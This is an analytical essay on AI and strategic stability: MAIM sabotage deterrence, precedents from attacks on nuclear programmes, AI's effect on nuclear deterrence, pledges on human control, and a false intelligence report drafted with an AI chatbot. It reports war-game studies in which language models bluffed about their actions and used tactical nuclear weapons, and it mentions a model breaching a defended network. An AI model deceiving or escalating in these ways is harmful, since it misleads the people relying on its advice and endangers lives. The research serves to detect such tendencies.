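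Physical attacks would do more damage, but leaders would need much more nerve to order them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could deter the saboteur. Because the United States has threatened to answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

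Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it doesn't end a project. A developer who expects attacks has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. Rivals could also threaten only the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, to push the developer towards safer ones. They also say the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

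They could go further, because delay matters more for an AI project than for most weapons programmes. A bomb is still useful if it arrives two years late, but if the leading AI project is only six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months wipes out its lead. Even theft might be enough. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's post argued that stealing a model's weights is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap, although a thief with fewer chips could not make equal use of them.

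A saboteur that delays its rival may take the lead and become the next target. The delay also does not reduce the risk of losing control of AI if the saboteur builds the same system. To avoid both problems, sabotage would have to lead to an agreement that slowed both sides.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, so there is evidence for the comparison with Iran on how long the effects of sabotage last and how the targeted countries respond.

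In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium, but then began the secret enrichment work that inspectors failed to find. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq was still working towards a bomb when it lost the Gulf War ten years later.

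Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for sabotaging a data centre. It made centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced them and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013.

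Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried again. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and could not easily replace what it had lost.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American officials said it had set the nuclear programme back about two years, while a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months.

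The exception was a new plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the International Atomic Energy Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. NEWSru.co.il's *МАГАТЭ не знает, где находятся более 400 кг обогащенного урана в Иране* (2026) ("The IAEA does not know where more than 400 kg of enriched uranium in Iran is") reported that the agency also could not locate more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 240 kg of uranium-235, more than nine times the agency's "significant quantity".

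The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, but Iran still did not let inspectors into the sites bombed the year before. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September.

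The attacks on Iran did enormous damage to buildings and machines, but they also left the outside world knowing much less about what remained. In the model, such a loss of knowledge lowers d, the chance of detection. If a first round of sabotage drives a project into hiding and d falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for the next attempt, racing is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15. That makes racing worthwhile again, even if sabotage ends every project that rivals find. Hendrycks and his co-authors want threats to lead to more openness, but Iran now gives the threats as its reason for refusing it.

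As long as an AI project needs a very large data centre, it might be harder to hide than an enrichment plant. It might also be easier to move, because staff can copy the weights and code to another site before or after an attack. An attacker would have to destroy enough chips to set the project back, and keep replacements from arriving.

None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons at the time. MAIM is mainly about the United States and China, which both have them. The closest precedent is from the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

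### Whether the threats would keep the peace

Nuclear deterrence is stable when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Under MAIM, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed. In the model at s = 0.5, each side gains by racing while the other holds back, and each then has a reason to attack the other.

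Some critics go too far when they extend this argument and treat superintelligence as infinitely valuable, so that even a tiny chance of getting it would justify any sacrifice. Leaders do not usually stake their country on a small chance of a vast reward, and superintelligence might kill them. MIRI grants that a cautious government might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the average gain favoured going ahead.

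Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more practical problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a state that ignores the threat loses it to sabotage. Since it loses about as much either way, it may as well try. The same is true in the model, where a state whose project fails loses only K. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that pressed on would face steadily harsher measures, and they do not believe any state would do so if it expected this. They may be right, but then much of the deterrence would come from the fear of a wider war rather than from the low-cost sabotage that made the idea attractive.

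The RAND researchers also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough. Arnold describes how this might end in war. If each government expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja say the fear comes from the race and agreed rules would calm it. They are right about the cause, and talking about limits should help, but a standing threat to attack also gives developers a reason to hide their work, which makes the fear worse.

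Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader in AI, because Russia cannot compete with the United States and China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove the threat from Russia.

Delaney has also tried to estimate how likely the whole argument is to hold. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's judgments. Because the second is for sabotage that actually takes place, much of the 25% covers cases in which the threat alone has failed to deter the United States.

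He separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM would be good. Someone who thinks AI will probably escape control unless there is a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more afraid of nuclear war would not.

### Alternatives, and what governments have done

MIRI wants to keep the threat but draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban. Inspectors can see a chip factory or a giant data centre more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But MIRI's line would stop advanced AI altogether, so governments would have to give up its benefits to avoid its dangers. They would also have to keep moving the line as training became more efficient.

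RAND researchers have proposed the opposite. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and strengthen its infrastructure against attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to slow the technology or win the race to it.

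Both plans would disperse, harden or back up the facilities that MAIM would keep exposed. They copy the nuclear powers' use of submarines, which made a first strike pointless. Such protection should reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also shield a reckless project from the one outside force that might stop it. Which approach is safer depends on whether one expects more harm from a war over AI or from an AI system that nobody controls.

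Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on China suggest that its experts see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If MAIM were already in effect, we might expect open threats by now, and MIRI asks why states have done so little beyond export controls. Governments may be sabotaging one another in secret, but a rival that hasn't noticed the sabotage has no reason to change its plans.

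The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could one day carry the warnings that MAIM depends on. Neither government appears to have said publicly which AI projects it would be willing to attack.

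## Whether AI weakens nuclear deterrence itself

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to fear superintelligence partly because it might defeat their nuclear forces. To do that, it would have to take away their second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them all at once. It could improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived. It could also disable the command system, so that the order to retaliate never arrived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani thought each would be very hard to achieve.

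### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a truck that carries a nuclear missile and survives by moving. Satellites, drones and radar collect far more images than people can examine, and AI can search them quickly for the shape or tracks of a launcher. The attacker then has to hit the launcher before it drives away.

Suppose a launcher travels at 60 km an hour and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. If the attacker's last sighting is 30 minutes old when the warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km, and covering that area would take about 100 warheads. If the sighting is ten minutes old, about 11 would be enough. AI could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads needed by shortening the delay between seeing a launcher and firing at it. But a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker would also need to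 fire from nearby or steer the warhead in flight.

Two wars give some evidence of how well militaries can find mobile missile launchers. In 1991 coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and a survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. In the 2026 war with Iran, American drones waited overhead for hidden launchers to appear, and AI helped sort targets. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Iran still fired thousands of drones and missiles. Finding launchers over several weeks is useful in a conventional war, but a nuclear first strike requires finding nearly all of them in an hour.

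Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and nearly all light, so navies mostly listen for them with sonar. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI could combine fainter clues, such as tiny changes in water temperature or the wake a submarine leaves behind. It also mentions neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, but wrongly says they come from missile exhausts. A submarine's reactor does emit neutrinos, but AI can pick a weak signal out of noise only if a sensor detects it. A thousand-tonne detector in Japan caught fewer than one neutrino a day from dozens of power reactors.

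A more practical method is to follow a submarine from port. According to the essay, Chinese analysts have considered using large groups of underwater drones to track American submarines through narrow passages. Small fleets are more vulnerable to this. Britain and France each aim to keep at least one missile submarine at sea, so a rival that could follow a single vessel might threaten the whole patrolling force.

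Countries can also use AI to hide their weapons. Underwater drones could copy a submarine's sound and adjust the imitation as the hunter adapts. If a country had five submarines at sea and 45 convincing decoys, an attacker able to sink ten of the 50 would on average hit only one real submarine. On land, Russia and Ukraine have both used decoys that resemble real weapons on cameras, radar and heat sensors. A country could also use AI to insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed or give its detection software misleading data.

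Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who studies AI and nuclear war, has argued that such deception could leave both sides less certain of what they see. This challenges the usual assumption that better AI makes the battlefield more transparent. Which side benefits probably depends on the terrain and the sensors, and neither government can be sure in advance because it doesn't know what the other has developed.

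### Improving missile defence

A long-range missile releases its warhead in space, often with lightweight decoys. There is no air to slow the decoys, so they travel alongside the warhead and the defender has to decide which objects to hit. AI might distinguish the warhead from the decoys by small differences in how they spin, cool or reflect radar. It could also assign interceptors faster than a human crew.

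The attacker can respond by making the warhead look like a decoy, for example by hiding it inside a balloon. The defender's software would then have to recognise tricks it had never seen, because countries keep their best decoys secret. More simply, the attacker can build more warheads. No treaty now limits how many long-range nuclear weapons Russia and the United States deploy, because New START expired in February 2026.

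AI also can't make up for a shortage of interceptors. In 2025 the United States had 44 designed to stop long-range missiles. If AI raised each one's chance of success to 90%, firing two at each warhead would stop it 99% of the time, but the 44 interceptors could then engage only 22 of the well over a thousand warheads Russia has ready to use.

The same defence looks more threatening after a first strike. If a surprise attack left a country with 20 warheads, those 44 interceptors would have about an 82% chance of stopping them all (0.99^20). This helps explain why Russia and China object to American defences that could not stop a full-scale attack. President Trump announced a much larger system, Golden Dome, in January 2025. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility that fear of such defences might lead rivals to automate their retaliation. Russia is already developing Poseidon,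 a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would avoid missile defences.

### Attacking command systems

The essay cites an estimate that American nuclear command relies on more than 250 separate systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. An attacker might use AI to find flaws in some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through a well-defended network in every run of the UK institute's test, so this threat is more plausible than it was a year earlier.

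Nuclear command is a much harder target than that network. Countries send orders by several independent routes, including satellites, cables, aircraft and low-frequency radio, and keep important parts off the internet. The attacker would have to silence all the routes at nearly the same moment, without having rehearsed on the real system. AI might imitate a leader's voice, but that wouldn't be enough, because American launch crews check the codes in an order against sealed copies. Defenders can search for flaws too. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions cybersecurity for nuclear command as one area where the Pentagon is introducing AI.

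Governments have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that would pass launch authority down if an attack cut off the leadership. These arrangements make attacking the command system less useful, but they also allow a launch without a decision by the leader at the time.

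An attack on command systems could unintentionally start a nuclear war. Some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a country might hack one to win a conventional battle and appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that autonomous weapons could similarly provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking sites linked to nuclear forces. He says India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war ended within days, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

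### Why a mistaken fear is still dangerous

A government might act on the fear of losing its ability to retaliate even while that ability still deters an attack. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 30% chance of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker would almost certainly hold back, because it would still face a 70% chance of retaliation. But no government would calmly accept a 30% chance of being disarmed.

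A government that feared a first strike could build more weapons or spread them out. It could also plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, before the incoming warheads landed. That would protect its missiles from a first strike, but it would make false alarms much more dangerous. If a country had ten serious false alarms over several decades, and each had a 1% chance of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one launch would be about 10%. If fear made leaders readier to believe the warnings, and the chance per alarm rose to 5%, the total would be about 40%.

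In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. AI Frontiers argues that these mistakes contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI makes similar ones more likely because outsiders can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many, but leaders seem much less willing to settle for that share of a rival's AI capability.

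The Modern War Institute essay points out that doubt about where a rival's weapons are may encourage spying and an arms race, but may also discourage a first strike. A leader who suspects that half the submarines detected are decoys has little reason to risk an attack that could miss the real ones. Deception is therefore safer when it makes an attacker doubt its targets than when it makes a defender doubt its warning system or its ability to retaliate.

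New missiles could add to the pressure by giving leaders less time. Boost-glide weapons manoeuvre towards their target through the atmosphere, below the view of many ground radars. AI Frontiers says they could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, compared with 15 to 30 now. That may overstate the change for the United States and Russia, whose satellites would still detect the launch, but leaders might not know until late in the flight where the weapon was going. A president with less than ten minutes would have no chance to debate the options at length. AI Frontiers notes that American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis and dropped them after days of argument.

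### AI in warning, planning and command

AI could assist with nuclear warning, planning and command without deciding to use the weapons. It could combine satellite and radar readings to estimate whether an attack had begun, suggest targets or compare possible responses, and keep messages moving when parts of the network fail. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would support and speed up human decisions.

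Analysts disagree somewhat about how quickly militaries are adding AI to nuclear command. Kimball says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put it into both nuclear command and their conventional forces. Scharre and Depp say nuclear uses are clearly "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence, planning, operations and office work. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This suggests that nuclear uses aren't a priority for China either, although a government might keep its most sensitive projects out of such requests.

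Warning of a nuclear attack is an especially difficult job to give to AI, because no country has ever detected a real one. Engineers can train a system on tests and simulations but can't check it against the event it is meant to recognise. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he thought a real American attack would involve many more and knew the system was new and unreliable. A person can add that kind of judgment only if they have knowledge beyond the machine's output and time to use it.

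People may also defer to a machine when they shouldn't, a habit researchers call automation bias. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and its crew shot the plane down. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Military crews have training and procedures that ordinary users lack, but they may have only minutes to object.

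### The pledges to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human role. Scharre and Depp consider China's agreement a valuable first step. AI Frontiers says it was easy to reach because neither leader would have considered handing this decision to a machine.

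The pledges still leave much unresolved. Stanford's Herbert Lin, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, complains that governments have not defined a "human in the loop". The phrase might require a person only to give the final order, or also to judge whether an attack is under way. If software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation, a human has made the decision, but on false information. Kimball therefore calls the principle necessary but insufficient.

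Russia has been more ambiguous, and has expressed willingness to deploy fully autonomous nuclear weapons such as Poseidon. North Korea went further in 2022, when it declared that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command. The threat is meant to deter an attack on the country's leaders, but in a crisis it would leave very little chance to correct a mistake.

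The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced two separate understandings. The day after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement he described is wider than the 2024 one because it covers all major military actions, but he did not mention nuclear weapons or define "major".

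Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but no agreement on its military use. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting on November 19. In their joint statement, the three leaders repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*). The statement does not mention AI, so Russia has still not joined the United States and China in a pledge on AI. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented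 summit*). But China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is smaller, so even a promise to hold them is a change.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House argued in November 2026 that governments had said they would not let AI make launch decisions but had not formally committed to that. They think AI may be one of the better opportunities for nuclear cooperation now that the older treaties are failing. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules agreed soon could apply before practices are settled. Companies have also published some of their methods for testing AI, which negotiators can discuss without revealing military secrets.

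Kimball would like a binding agreement on human control and technical talks about "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. No country is likely to let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command, so rivals would have to take much of this on trust. A government would still have good reason to install firebreaks, because they would protect it from its own errors. Kimball also recommends moving away from plans for immediate retaliation. This would give people more time to question a warning, whether or not AI produced it.

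### What language models did in war games

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed states. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a state, against one of the other models or a copy of itself. Each turn, the models assessed their opponent, announced an action and then chose one from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could bluff by choosing a different action from the one they had announced. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model chose, to imitate accidents in war.

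At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in, although some reduced their level of violence. The 95% figure counts games with at least one tactical strike, and each game had many turns. AI Frontiers describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which could suggest that they did so at nearly every decision.

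An earlier experiment, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, found much less nuclear use. It tested five models that are now long out of date. Each model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but they rarely launched nuclear strikes. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was that it had the weapons and should use them.

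Payne's games began with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, whereas some of Rivera's began in peace, so the difference between the two results does not show that newer models are more warlike. Neither result shows that AI is more warlike than people, since that would require people to play the same games. The models also had no cities to lose, and they may have treated nuclear war as a dramatic turn in a story.

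Leo Keay, who builds on Payne's work, agrees that it offers "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". His *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes hundreds of simulated runs of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. Keay gave his model military doctrine and historical cases, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. The model tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its country faced collapse, and usually in limited strikes. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. That agreement is encouraging, but he also gave the model lessons from earlier war games, so the two methods were not fully independent.

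AI Frontiers argues that the scenario is unrealistic because leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would face a public that distrusts AI, and authoritarian leaders guard their power even more closely. Militaries also need AI less for nuclear strikes, which mostly aim at large targets chosen in advance, than for finding moving targets. These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will launch the missiles, but they are less reassuring about AI advice. An officer might ask a model for five responses and pass on the three most aggressive without the president knowing where they came from. Experiments like Payne's are most useful for finding aggressive tendencies in models before anyone relies on their advice.

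### The false report about a Chinese ship

The risk from AI-assisted advice became clearer in September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

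Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as an official report, so it looked like the documents commanders were used to trusting. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

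American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel planning to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI and discovered the mistake. The Jerusalem Post instead credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with discovering it. The military called off the operation.

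One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The claim that it was false is hard to check because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The sources were anonymous, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Nobody has suggested that either country prepared nuclear weapons.

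A rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented this. A person asked the chatbot, a person circulated the answer and other people ordered the preparations. The safeguard that worked was somebody checking where the information came from before acting on it. A label on the report saying that AI had identified the cargo might have prompted that check sooner. The officials also had time to check, because a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea. Officers warned of incoming missiles would have half an hour at most.
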